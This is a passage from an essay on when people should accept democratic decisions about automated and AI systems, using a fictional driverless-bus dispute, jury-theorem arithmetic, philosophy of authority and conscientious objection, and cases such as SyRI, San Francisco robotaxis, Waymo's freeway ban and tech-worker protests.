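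Human officials can be hard to understand too. A clerk may be unable to say why an application struck her as doubtful, but the applicant can ask for her reasons and compare them with the rule, and a tribunal can reject them. Some automated steps also replace judgements that nobody used to explain. A camera that reads number plates in the bus lane, for example, does what a traffic warden did at a glance.

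So a council can sometimes authorise an opaque system. It should at least decide in public to use it, give its reasons, and let people appeal to someone who decides without the system. Even then, many of those wrongly refused may never appeal. To catch such errors, staff could decide a hundred applications afresh each month and publish how often they disagreed with the system. If the council refused to allow appeals or any other check, residents could not find out whether officials were carrying out the policy they had voted for.

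Secrecy about results can do similar damage. The engineer can accept losing the vote on the buses partly because a few years of accident records may prove her right. If the contract made those records the supplier's trade secret, she would probably lose every later vote too, because she could never produce the figures.

Some decisions are hard to reverse but not objectionable in this way. A fifteen-year contract with an expensive exit clause limits what future councils can do, as does building a bridge, but voters can still see what they are paying for and complain about it. The secret records are worse because they prevent people from discovering the mistake.

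### Limits in law

The law already prohibits some uses of AI, even if a local vote approves them. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain kinds of social scoring, among other practices. It also bans employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The bus company could not use AI to detect resentment in the dispatcher's face, even if all his colleagues voted for it.

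Waldron has no reason to object to a list like this, because legislators wrote it. But the list is also a political compromise. The Act generally bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, yet it lets member states allow it for purposes such as finding victims of abduction. People can reasonably argue that the list bans too much or too little, and a practice is not acceptable just because legislators left it off.

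Courts sometimes set limits on legislatures as well. The Netherlands had legislated for a system called SyRI, which combined personal data held by different public bodies to pick out people who might be committing benefit fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that this legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights and was not binding. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but they found the legislation too hard for outsiders to understand and check, and concluded that it did not strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy.

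Waldron opposes this kind of ruling, in which unelected judges set aside national legislation because of a disputed right. The limit it sets is also narrower than it first appears. The court's main concern was that the system was not transparent or verifiable enough, so a more open version might have survived.

Teachers in Houston had less success with a substantive argument. Their school district used a private company's secret formula to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores, and relied on these estimates when deciding whom to dismiss. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' procedural claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check whether the estimates were correct. He rejected their substantive claim because the constitutional test required only a rational connection between the estimates and the district's aim of improving teaching, which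 even a crude measure could provide.

Secrecy troubled the judges in both cases. In The Hague, it helped show that the legislation violated a substantive right, but in Houston it supported only a demand for better procedure. Under the Houston ruling, a district that let teachers check their scores could have kept using a poor measure to dismiss them. The judge did not have to decide whether the ratings were a good way to judge teachers, so the ruling is weak evidence that they were fair.

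### When a company refuses

A company can also refuse what most people want. Suppose the firm that supplies the driving software surveys 1,000 residents about how the buses should operate. Seventy per cent want the cameras to report drunk passengers to the police, and sixty per cent want the buses to spend less time at each stop. The supplier refuses both requests, saying that reporting passengers would violate their privacy and that shortening the stops would mean paying for new safety tests.

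These refusals need different justifications. If the reporting would violate passengers' rights, a vote could not have authorised it, and the supplier needs no special authority to decline to take part. Residents could properly decide the time spent at stops, so in refusing on that point the supplier is putting its costs ahead of their preference. Its contract may entitle it to do so, but it cannot claim to be protecting anyone's rights.

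The second refusal matters most if the city has no other supplier, because the firm then effectively decides how long the buses wait, and residents cannot overrule it.

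## Objections on grounds of safety

The engineer thinks the buses will injure more people than the council expects. She does not accuse the council of taking away anyone's rights. A fair vote cannot make the buses safer, but it may be evidence that they are safe. Nine of the eleven councillors disagreed with her, so she has to ask how much to trust her own figures.

### Three ways to call the buses unsafe

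The bus figures are fictional. The test buses drove 2 million km, mostly in dry weather, and seriously injured two people, a rate of one per million km. The night service will cover 2 million km a year, so at that rate it would seriously injure two people a year. The officials allowed for bad weather by raising the rate to 1.5 per million km, which gives their estimate of three a year. The engineer thinks the rate will be 3 per million km, or six a year. The council requires the expected number of serious injuries to stay below four a year.

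The officials and the engineer agree about the injury rate on dry roads. If 40% of the driving is on wet or icy roads, the officials must be assuming 2.25 serious injuries per million km in those conditions, and the engineer 6. Nobody has measured the actual rate, but it doesn't depend on the vote, so it provides an independent standard for judging which estimate is more accurate.

A nurse at the city hospital might believe the officials' estimate and still object to the limit. Suppose the staffed buses injured about one person a year, and she thinks the city should not accept more injuries than that to save £2 million. If later buses kept enough tired or drunk people from driving home, the service might prevent more injuries than it caused. But she and the council could agree on the facts and still disagree about how many injuries a cheaper service is worth. That is largely a question of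 values, and within a reasonable range the council has a much better claim to settle it by vote than to settle a factual question such as what happens on wet roads.

An objector may instead have new evidence. Suppose that after the vote the manufacturer tests the buses in the rain, and they skid far more often than anyone expected. Someone who objects because of these results need not think the council made a mistake, and may even have voted for the buses. The council approved them on condition that they met its limit, so she is only asking it to apply its own rule. The council can't answer her by pointing to the vote, because the councillors hadn't seen the results.

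People often switch between these objections without noticing. If the engineer loses the argument about wet roads and then says that even three injuries are too many, she is now making the nurse's objection, and her knowledge of the test records gives her no special authority on that question.

### How much evidence is a 9 to 2 vote?

The best-known reason to trust a majority on a factual question is a theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It covers a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter. The majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

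Suppose each of the eleven councillors has a 60% chance of being right about whether the buses meet the limit. The majority will then be right about 75% of the time. With 101 such councillors, the figure would be about 98%.

A lopsided vote is stronger evidence than a close one. Suppose the engineer starts out thinking the buses are equally likely to be safe (meaning they meet the limit) or unsafe. A councillor who is right 60% of the time is one and a half times as likely to vote "safe" if the buses are safe as if they are unsafe. Each "safe" vote therefore multiplies the odds that the buses are safe by 1.5, and each "unsafe" vote divides them by 1.5. The two votes against cancel two of the nine in favour, and the remaining seven give odds of 1.5 to the power of 7, or about 17 to 1, that the buses are safe.

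In *The Paradox of Persisting Opposition* (2002), Goodin argues that if voters treated one another's votes as evidence in this way, even fairly small majorities should persuade the losing side, and opposition should disappear. He considers this a jarring result for democratic theory. On these assumptions, the engineer would indeed need a good reason to keep her view.

She might, for example, know of a test result that is twenty times more likely if the buses are unsafe than if they are safe. That would narrowly outweigh the vote, leaving her about 54% confident that the buses are unsafe. This calculation works only if the councillors had not seen the result. If they had studied it and still voted for the buses, their votes would already reflect their assessment of it.

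The 60% is also a guess. If every voter's competence is fixed at that level, only the margin in votes matters, and a vote of 507 to 500 would also give odds of 17 to 1. This is hard to believe, because such an even split suggests that the voters did little better than guess. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, drop the assumption that we know how competent the voters are, and find that the size of the group then also matters. Goodin and a co-author later pointed out that a 60–40 split in a large electorate fits an average competence of either 60% or 40%. We can't tell which from the result alone, so a big majority may just mean that most people made the same mistake.

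The engineer should also consider that the councillors were voting on whether to run the buses. A councillor who privately expected five injuries might have supported the motion for the £2 million, and his vote would then be no evidence that the buses meet the limit. She would learn more by asking each councillor which estimate they believed and why.

### One briefing for eleven councillors

The councillors all read the same official briefing, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Secret ballots would not solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes can be correlated even when no voter influences another, because shared evidence sways them all the same way.

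Suppose the briefing is misleading one time in five, and each councillor is right 70% of the time when it is sound but only 20% of the time when it is misleading. Each councillor is still right 60% of the time on average, and the majority is right about 74% of the time, almost as often as before. But a 9 to 2 vote that the buses are safe now gives odds of less than 3 to 1 that they are, because such a vote could easily follow either a sound briefing on safe buses or a misleading briefing on unsafe ones.

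Adding councillors would not help much either. However many of them read this briefing, their majority would be right only about 80% of the time, because that is how often the briefing is sound. The engineer objects that the briefing understates the danger on wet roads, so the number of people who relied on it gives her little reason to accept their decision.

Public hearings give all the councillors the same evidence, which makes their errors less independent, but they also give each councillor more information. If the engineer testified and nine councillors considered her testimony carefully, she should give their votes more weight than if they had only read the summary.

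The nurse has less reason than the engineer to change her mind. *Rationalizing Persisting Opposition* argues that majorities can be good evidence about shared facts but lack the same authority about evaluations. A vote can therefore be useful evidence about the facts, even though it can't determine them. The council can choose the limit for everyone, but nine votes for a limit of four give the nurse little reason to think four is right.

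### Waiting for the accident records

The engineer might accept the vote for now and see how many people the buses injure. Suppose they seriously injure six people in the first year. If injuries happen independently at a steady rate, about one year in twelve would have six or more even if the officials' estimate of three is correct. Exactly six injuries in a year is roughly three times as likely on the engineer's estimate as on the officials'.

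One such year would not outweigh a vote that gave odds of 17 to 1 against her, but three would, because together they are about 32 times as likely if she is right as if she is wrong. If the shared briefing reduced those odds to less than 3 to 1, however, one year would be just enough.

After three such years the buses would have injured eighteen people. That is a good reason to look for evidence that arrives sooner, such as near misses or a trial on wet roads, and to decide in advance what result would reopen the decision.

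### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

Even if the engineer remains convinced that the council is wrong, she may wonder whether she should comply. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that the point of an authority is to help people do what they already have reason to do. On his "service conception", the usual way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you will act better on the reasons that apply to you by following their directives than by following your own judgement. Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, lists two further conditions. The directives should be based on reasons that already apply to you, and acting correctly in the matter should be more important than deciding for yourself.

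A bus driver may have authority over passengers about when it is safe to stand up, because he can see the road ahead. A passenger who follows his instructions will fall less often than one who looks out of the side window and decides for herself.

Raz held that a legitimate directive replaces the reasons it was based on rather than adding to them. Perry, in *Plainly Wrong*, sets out an argument for treating experts' beliefs the same way. Suppose you give an expert's view a lot of weight but follow your own judgement whenever you still think the balance of evidence is against her. In those cases you will be right only as often as you would have been without her, which is probably less often than she is.

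This seems to require people to obey an authority even when it is obviously wrong. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz distinguishes clear mistakes from great ones with the example of adding up a long list of numbers. If exactly one of the numbers includes a fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only slightly. Another total might be off by thousands, but nobody could tell without redoing the whole sum. Raz takes no view on whether clearly mistaken directives are binding. He argues that even if they are not, an authority can still do its job, since people can spot a clear mistake without reviewing everything the authority considered.

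If the officials had multiplied 1.5 injuries per million km by 2 million km and written down two instead of three, anyone could see the mistake. If the engineer is right, their error about wet roads is larger, but finding it took weeks with the test records. On this view, people should normally put up with errors that are this hard to find, because if everyone had to check for them before complying, there would be little point in having an authority.

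That is worrying, because the worst mistakes about AI systems are often hard to find without studying the data. The engineer can reply that she has already checked the data, so deferring would save her no work. Raz also accepted that an authority's scope can vary from person to person, and thought that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. The engineer may be in a similar position on braking distances. But the city can have only one bus service, and it could not keep a timetable if every engineer who disagreed with the council ran the depot by her own figures. The engineer therefore has a reason to go along with a common decision even where she knows more than the people who made it.

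*Raz on Authority and Democracy* objects that Raz leaves out the reasons to comply that come from a procedure's fairness. This seems right, because Christiano's objection to overriding one's neighbours would hold even if the engineer's estimates were usually better than the council's.

Perry himself addresses the narrower question of when an appeal court should reject a trial judge's finding of fact. He thinks a court that believes both that the judge is the better fact-finder and that the judge got this fact wrong should give up whichever belief it is less sure of. For example, if your doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life, you should stop regarding her as the better judge of what you should take.

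Suppose an independent panel supports the officials, and the engineer is 90% sure that the panel judges injury rates better than she does. She should keep her objection if she is 99% sure that the panel left out all the driving in the rain, but defer to the panel if she is only 70% sure that its wet-weather figure is too low.

### People who bear the risk but had no vote

Suppose the buses pass through a village outside the city boundary without stopping, and one of the three injuries expected each year will happen there. The city's residents get cheaper transport in return for the risk, but the villagers get nothing and had no vote.

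The villagers' lack of a vote does not affect whether the engineer's estimate is right, although they may know something useful, such as which bend floods in winter. It matters a great deal for the limit on a community's right to make its own mistakes, because that right does not cover mistakes that endanger outsiders.

The council could reply that all traffic puts outsiders at risk, that the villagers also drive through the city, and that nobody could run a bus if every pedestrian without a vote could veto it. That is a good reply when each side puts the other at roughly equal risk, but here only the city is imposing a new risk. The council could at least keep the danger in the village no higher than it was with staffed buses, or add a stop and give the villagers a say. If it does none of these, it cannot fairly tell them that they lost the vote.

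### Lawful systems that are still dangerous

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company's claim that its system complies with the law does not fully answer a safety objection. Under Article 79, national authorities that oversee products on the market evaluate an AI system if they have sufficient reason to think it presents a risk. If the system does not meet the Act's requirements, they can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it.

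According to the European Commission's *Article 82* (text as amended up to July 2026), if an authority finds in this evaluation that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests, it must require the company to remove that risk. The company must correct every affected system it has made available in the Union, and the Commission decides whether the national measure was justified.

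Vehicles mostly come under separate European safety rules, so a hospital is a better example than the buses. Suppose a hospital buys software that ranks emergency patients, and the software passes all the required tests. Nurses then find that it repeatedly places people with mild early signs of a stroke too low in the queue. The authority can require a correction even if the hospital chose the software by a fair procedure and the supplier broke no rule.

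The articles do not specify how much risk is too much. Article 79 takes its definition of risk from product safety law, which refers to risk beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable". If the software delays treatment for two stroke patients a year but speeds it up for fifty others, people could agree on those figures but disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. An authority that requires a change is then making a judgement about values as well as facts, which is a good reason for someone else to review its decision.

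### San Francisco's robotaxis

On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger transport in the state, voted 3 to 1 to let the companies Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. According to Reuters' *California agency approves San Francisco robotaxi expansion amid heavy opposition* (2023), the city's transport and safety agencies and many residents were opposed.

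City officials had spent months asking the state to delay the vote. They complained, The Verge reported, that driverless cars had stopped traffic, blocked buses and obstructed emergency vehicles. The commission answered that the companies had met the state's requirements. After the vote, the city asked for a suspension of both approvals, claiming that it would otherwise suffer serious harm, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). The city's residents were also in something like the villagers' position. They could vote for the governor, who appoints the commissioners, but so could everyone else in California, and the city's elected officials had no vote on the commission.

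In the announcement by the CPUC (2023), Commissioner John Reynolds conceded that "we do not yet have the data" to compare driverless cars with human drivers, but said he believed in their potential to make roads safer. Neither side could prove its case, and they disagreed partly about whether the city should have to show that the cars were more dangerous or the commission should have to show that they were safer.

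On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues a separate permit that every operator needs, suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise denied withholding video of the dragging. The commission also suspended the permit it had issued to Cruise.

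The city's claim that the evidence was too thin was already sound in August, when a commissioner who voted for the approval said much the same. The crash supports the city's case less than it seems to. The city had mainly warned about cars blocking streets and fire engines, and a single crash, which a human driver started, cannot show whether Cruise's cars injured more people per mile than human drivers did.

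A different vote would not necessarily have prevented the crash. Cruise and Waymo already had permission to carry passengers without a driver, free of charge, throughout the city at any time. If the commission had refused, Cruise would have lost the fares and might have run fewer cars, but it could have kept driving. The same vote approved Waymo, which kept its permits and later expanded. The commission could not have known in August what Cruise would tell regulators after a crash in October.

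The case shows the value of a permit that a regulator can suspend quickly. It also shows the weakness of the commission's answer in August. The companies had met the licensing requirements, but that did not disprove the city's claim that the cars were causing danger on the street.

### Waymo and the freeways

Much more evidence was available three years later, in August 2026, when the commission allowed Waymo to expand across 18 California counties. By then its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a driver, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026). A company spokesperson estimated that the cars had reduced collisions causing serious injuries by 94%. If Waymo's own figure is even roughly right, it would be hard to defend a general claim that its cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Deaths are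 harder to judge because somewhat more than one person dies for every 100 million miles driven on American roads, which makes even 220 million miles a small sample.

The commission had looked beyond the average. Infobae's *El vacío regulatorio que te permite viajar gratis en Waymo* (2026) reports that the commission questioned Waymo in May about a power cut the previous December, when more than 60 of its cars got stuck in San Francisco's traffic. After a drivers' union complained, it also asked how the company kept children from riding alone. The objections from the city's emergency services in 2023 and from the union in 2026 both concerned particular situations that injuries per mile may not capture.

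In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three cars had driven into an active construction closure and another had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo had paused its freeway service in May after similar incidents, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and returned to the freeways in July. The November incidents therefore cast doubt on the recall repair as well as the cars. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

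Waymo said that the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. This doesn't undermine the department's decision. A car driving into a closed lane is evidence of what may happen the next time people are working there, and the department did not have to wait until a car hit one of them. A very good average is also compatible with an unusual danger to road workers, just as the test buses' good record in dry weather is compatible with the engineer's fears about rain. (Claims about how reliable autonomous weapons are raise the same difficulty.)

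Waymo could still use ordinary streets under the restriction, which Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) attributes to rules from April that let the department restrict part of a company's operations. A similar power would suit the bus case. If the engineer turned out to be right about wet roads, the council could put staff back on the buses when it rained, provided they could take over the driving, and leave the rest of the service unchanged.

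The choice of measure matters too. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as it put more cars on the road. The rate shows whether the cars are getting safer, but someone who lives on a busy route may care more about the total. The council's limit is a total, so if the night buses proved popular and the city doubled their mileage, they would injure six people a year at the officials' rate. The service would then break the council's condition even though the engineer had been wrong about the rain.

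## Objections on grounds of conscience

If the accident records show that the officials were right and the buses seriously injure three people a year, the engineer should drop her objection. The dispatcher would still refuse to release the buses, because he is worried about passengers falling ill with no staff on board, not about crashes.

The dispatcher is also asking for less than the engineer, who wants the council to change what happens to everyone. He can accept that the council had the right to decide, that the buses will run and that a colleague will release them. The council can grant his request by changing only the depot's rota, without admitting that its rule is wrong.

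His objection may still rest partly on facts. If he believes an ambulance would take half an hour to reach a bus, the council can show him the response times. If the council installs a video link to a nurse and he still refuses, he should be able to say what the link lacks.

### Rawls and Raz on refusal

In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls uses "conscientious refusal" to mean disobeying, on grounds of conscience, a law or official order that applies fairly directly to the person refusing. His examples include a pacifist who will not serve in the army and Jehovah's Witnesses who will not salute the flag. Unlike people who engage in civil disobedience, they are not appealing to the majority's sense of justice, and their reasons may be religious. They hope never to have occasion to disobey. Rawls calls hidden disobedience of this kind "conscientious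 evasion", a term that would describe a dispatcher who phoned in sick whenever he was due to work at night.

Rawls rejects the idea that the law must always give way to conscience, since a sincere believer in human sacrifice has no claim to practise it. How far a society should tolerate a moral outlook depends on whether that outlook can have an equal place in a just system of liberty. He thinks pacifists deserve respect, even if they are wrong about wars of self-defence, because their beliefs are close to the principles of justice and their protests warn citizens about what governments tend to do. The dispatcher could defend his objection in a similar way, since even people who think he exaggerates might be glad that somebody at the depot worries about passengers who fall ill.

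Rawls holds that a soldier may refuse an order that plainly violates principles of justice, because his duty not to become the agent of grave injustice outweighs his duty to obey. He need not comply while he waits for an appeal. But reasonable people disagree about unstaffed buses, so the dispatcher can't easily claim that the injustice is plain. He needs an argument that would protect him even if he were mistaken.

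In *The Authority of Law* (1979), Joseph Raz argues that a state that respects people's autonomy has a reason not to force them to do what they believe is morally wrong, because their moral convictions are central to their sense of who they are. This reason applies even when the convictions are mistaken. Raz thinks it is strongest when a law protects only the objector, or a public good to which one person's contribution makes almost no difference, and much weaker when refusing to comply would harm a particular person.

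Raz also saw drawbacks in a legal right to object. People can lie about their convictions or deceive themselves, and officials have to pry into private beliefs to check. He therefore preferred to avoid the conflict where possible, for instance by relying on volunteers. The bus company could ask for volunteers to release the night buses before ordering anyone to do it. If enough people come forward, nobody has to judge whether the dispatcher's objection is sincere.

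### Does a sincere objector speak up?

Raz is more willing to protect private refusal than political lawbreaking. He denies that there is a right to civil disobedience in a liberal state, because the law there already protects people's right to take part in politics. Kimberley Brownlee's *Conscience and Conviction* (2012) reverses this ranking. In an interview with Marshall, also titled *conscience and conviction*, she argues that people who disobey privately or evasively give others reason to doubt their sincerity, because they are unwilling to let others see what they believe and argue with them about it. She concludes that open dissent has a better claim to protection than private disobedience.

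*False Convictions and True Conscience* (Delmas, 2015) lists four conditions that Brownlee sets for a genuine conviction that something is wrong. The person must avoid doing it as far as they can, judge it wrong when others do it, accept the risks of acting on their belief, and be willing to explain their reasons. A dispatcher who phones in sick to avoid releasing the buses fails at least the third condition. One who tells his manager why he won't release them, and gives up his night bonus, may meet all four.

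The second condition is compatible with his modest request. If he thinks releasing the buses is wrong, he has to think that the colleague who releases them acts wrongly. But he can also believe that he has no right to stop her, just as the councillor who lost the vote could think the result mistaken and still instruct officials to carry it out.

Brownlee requires convictions to pass modest tests of logic and evidence, but not to be correct. She gives the example of parents who try to cure their daughter's diabetes by prayer alone, although she is visibly dying and they would have taken her to a doctor for a broken leg. Brownlee says this is not a genuine conscientious conviction and does not exempt them from ordinary standards of childcare.

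Delmas objects that the four conditions exclude many core beliefs that we would want to call convictions. This seems right, because a dispatcher with three children and no savings may keep quiet for fear of dismissal, and a shy one may be unable to defend a belief he has held all his life. Openness is good evidence of sincerity, but we can infer little from silence where speaking up is dangerous. Brownlee's argument is a better reason to protect people who speak up than to distrust those who don't. It also counts less against someone who asks his manager for a different shift, since he has hidden nothing from the person who needs to know.

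### Who covers the night shift?

Employers and courts usually ask whether an objector is sincere, how closely the task involves him in what he thinks is wrong, how much his refusal would burden others, and whether someone else can do the job. Suppose ten dispatchers at a depot take turns covering the night shift alone, so that each works 36 or 37 nights a year.

Sincerity is hard to check here because many people would like to avoid night work. The company could offer the dispatcher an equally unpopular duty, such as early shifts on Sundays. If he accepts, the company has some evidence that he is sincere without questioning him about his beliefs. American conscription law similarly required men who objected to all military service to do civilian work instead.

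The dispatcher is close to the act because he sends out each bus himself, while a payroll clerk at the same company is much further from it. But closeness is partly a matter of opinion. Rawls's examples of conscientious refusal include Thoreau, who would not pay a tax because he thought it would make him an agent of injustice. If that reasoning applied at the depot, the clerk could refuse to pay the people who maintain the buses, and almost anyone else could refuse their own part of the work.

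If one dispatcher stops working nights, the other nine each have to cover about four extra nights a year. They may not mind. If seven stop, the remaining three have to work about 122 nights each, and some of them may have doubts about the buses too. The paper *Quotas* proposes limiting the number of objectors in abortion services. With a limit of two, the other eight dispatchers would each work about 46 nights a year. But if four people applied, the company would have to choose between equally sincere objectors, perhaps by lot, and two of them would have to act against their consciences because they were unlucky.

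Critics also complain that exemptions reward strong conviction and neglect good reasons. The engineer got an appeal after spending weeks with the test records, while the dispatcher gets a new rota because of strong feelings. This is less unfair than it sounds, because they asked for different things. If the council ordered the engineer to sign a certificate saying the buses were safe, she would also have a very strong conscience claim.

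Another difficulty is that the dispatcher took the job voluntarily and could leave. *Conscientious objection to intentional killing* reports the view that moral integrity supports at most a duty to accommodate employees as a "moral courtesy", and that significant burdens on patients, colleagues or the employer would outweigh this duty. That seems harsh on someone who accepted the job when every bus had a driver. The company changed what the work involved, so it has more reason to accommodate him than to accommodate someone it hired afterwards.

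### Doctors who decline

Most of the recent argument about exemptions concerns medicine. *Do not harm* distinguishes absolutists, who would let health workers refuse anything, including referral, from those who think refusal is incompatible with the job. Most writers accept some compromise between the two.

Savulescu (2006) argues in *Conscientious objection in medicine* that a doctor's conscience has little place in modern medical care. He says that the law, a just use of limited resources and the patient's informed wishes should determine what care a patient receives, and that people who are unwilling to provide it "should not be doctors". According to BioEdge's summary, he also argues that patients who have to search for a willing doctor get unequal care, and that the system favours religious scruples, since a doctor who thought that sick elderly people should go untreated could not refuse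 to treat them on grounds of conscience.

The American bioethicist Mark Wicclair defends a compromise in which a doctor may refuse if patients still get information and timely care and colleagues do not bear too much of the burden. According to *Should Physicians Be Permitted to Refuse Follow-Up Care to Patients*, Wicclair also suggests the objection should rest on a value consistent with the core values of medicine. Savulescu doubts that such compromises work. Writing for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, he says patients face delays or refusals even where the rules require objectors to refer them to someone else.

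Savulescu has the stronger argument in a town with one clinic. In a large hospital, the delay may be only minutes, and Wicclair's conditions look easy to meet. Savulescu's rule also depends heavily on the law being decent. The physician Shimon Glick, one of his critics, responded by asking about countries where torture takes place.

Suppose a hospital's software ranks emergency patients, and a nurse refuses to follow it because she believes that a person should decide who waits. Unlike a doctor who declines to perform an abortion, she isn't withholding care, because she will assess the patients herself. She can also appeal to a core value of nursing, attention to the individual patient. But if the software spots strokes that she would miss, her patients get worse care because of her refusal, and Wicclair's condition about patients would count against her, however good her motives. If instead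 the software misses strokes that she would spot, she also has a safety objection, and moving her to another ward would leave the patients in danger.

Savulescu and Schuklenk (2016), in *Doctors Have no Right to Refuse Medical Assistance in Dying*, suggest removing the right to object, selecting people without objections for the relevant specialities, or letting people outside the medical profession provide the service. The bus company could copy each of these, and could go further by having software release the buses. That would spare the dispatcher's conscience, but it would also remove the last person who could refuse on a night when refusing was plainly right.

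### Refusing one war

The dispatcher objects to unstaffed buses at night, not to all automation. The US Supreme Court considered a similarly selective objection in *Gillette v. United States* (1971), which FindLaw reproduces. Guy Gillette was willing to fight in national defence or in a United Nations peacekeeping war, but he thought the Vietnam War unjust and failed to report for induction. Louis Negre, a devout Catholic, reached the same view of the war after his infantry training and applied for a discharge. The law exempted only people who opposed "participation in war in any form". Both men lost, with only Justice Douglas dissenting, although nobody questioned their sincerity.

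The main reason was fairness. The Court said that objections to a particular war could rest on a "virtually limitless variety of beliefs", about its aims, its legality or the weapons used, and that events could change them. Officials would struggle to separate conscience from ordinary political disagreement. Of two men with the same complaint, the better educated or better advised might succeed. People who went to war could then conclude that the selection was arbitrary and become bitter about it. (Brownlee's requirement that objectors explain themselves invites the same worry about education.)

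The government had also argued that its opponents were reopening a political decision. The Court accepted this only in part, because Congress had presumably also considered and rejected the views of people who opposed all war, yet had exempted them. The Court did not recognize a general government interest in suppressing individual claims to noncompliance, and it said Congress could reasonably have exempted selective objectors.

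Rawls took nearly the opposite view of which refusal mattered more. He thought that exempting pacifists would do the state little harm, since few people would ever share their view. Selective refusal, in which people object only to particular wars, challenges a government more because an unjust war may become impossible to continue if enough people refuse. He considered this an advantage, given how often states go to war for bad reasons. So the possibility that mass refusal will defeat a decision is not always a reason to reject exemptions. It is a stronger reason if the decision was fair and the objectors are wrong, but an exemption scheme has to work without assuming that anyone knows which side is right.

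Nehushtan (2017), in *Civic Conscience, Selective Conscientious Objection and Lack of Choice*, denies that calling an objection "selective" has any significant moral or practical implications. The Court's practical worry seems much weaker outside conscription. If an army excuses one man, it may send another to risk his life, whereas a software firm can often move a programmer from a weapons project to a hospital project. Most conscience claims about AI are selective, since few of the people who build it object to all of it. An employer that recognised only objections to AI as such would therefore probably protect few of its employees.

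### Can a company have a conscience?

Companies sometimes refuse work on moral grounds, as Anthropic did when it rejected terms the US military wanted. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the US Supreme Court allowed a family-owned chain of craft shops to refuse on religious grounds to cover certain contraceptives in its employees' health insurance. The majority reasoned that protecting the company's religious freedom protected the people who owned and controlled it. Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that exercising a religion is characteristic of natural persons, and that the employees might not share the owners' beliefs.

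The majority's reasoning treats the company's conscience as shorthand for its owners' consciences. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group's judgements can differ from its members'. Suppose three directors agree that the firm should refuse a contract only if the use is harmful and the firm would be directly responsible. The first director thinks both are true, the second thinks only that the use is harmful, and the third thinks only that the firm would be responsible. If they vote on each question separately, both pass by two to one and the firm refuses, although only the first director thinks it should.

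The firm has then acted on a principle, and others can hold it to that principle later. But the arguments for exempting people do not easily apply to firms. Raz was concerned with people's sense of who they are, and Brownlee appeals to respect for "reasoning and feeling beings". If someone forced this firm to accept the contract, the first director might suffer, but the firm would feel nothing. A company usually has a simpler defence, because it is generally free to turn down a contract for any lawful reason. Its moral reasons matter more when the law removes that freedom or when the company has already promised to do the work.

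### Staff who object to AI contracts

The best-known refusal by AI workers began in 2018, when Google employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 of them eventually signed a letter asking Google to leave the project and promise never to build "warfare technology", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google dropped the pledge on weapons.

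The signatories wanted more than the dispatcher does. They asked Google to stop the work, so moving them all to other teams would not have satisfied them. Those who resigned avoided taking part in it, but they gave up their jobs to do so.

In 2025, Microsoft employees protested against the company's sale of cloud and AI services to the Israeli military. Two engineers interrupted its anniversary event in April and lost their jobs within days. In August the company dismissed four more employees over protests that included a sit-in at its president's office. In September it cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's president credited the newspaper's reporting, so it is hard to tell how much the protests contributed. None of the dismissed employees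 had merely asked to work on something else, so their treatment is weak evidence of how the company would respond to such a request.

In November 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter criticising the speed of the company's AI development. They asked for non-managers to have a say in how the company uses AI, and for a ban on using it for violence, surveillance or mass deportation. In February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to refuse to let the military use their AI for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March. She said the company had rushed the announcement before defining the safeguards, a largely procedural objection.

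These employees generally had no vote on the decisions they contested, so a manager could not tell them, as the council could tell the dispatcher, that they had an equal say and lost. He could say that they had agreed to follow reasonable instructions, and that someone who objects to a firm's customers can work elsewhere. That is a fair reply to an employee who wants to decide whom the firm supplies, but a weaker one to an employee who asks only for a transfer, particularly if the firm hired her for civilian work or withdrew a promise it had published.

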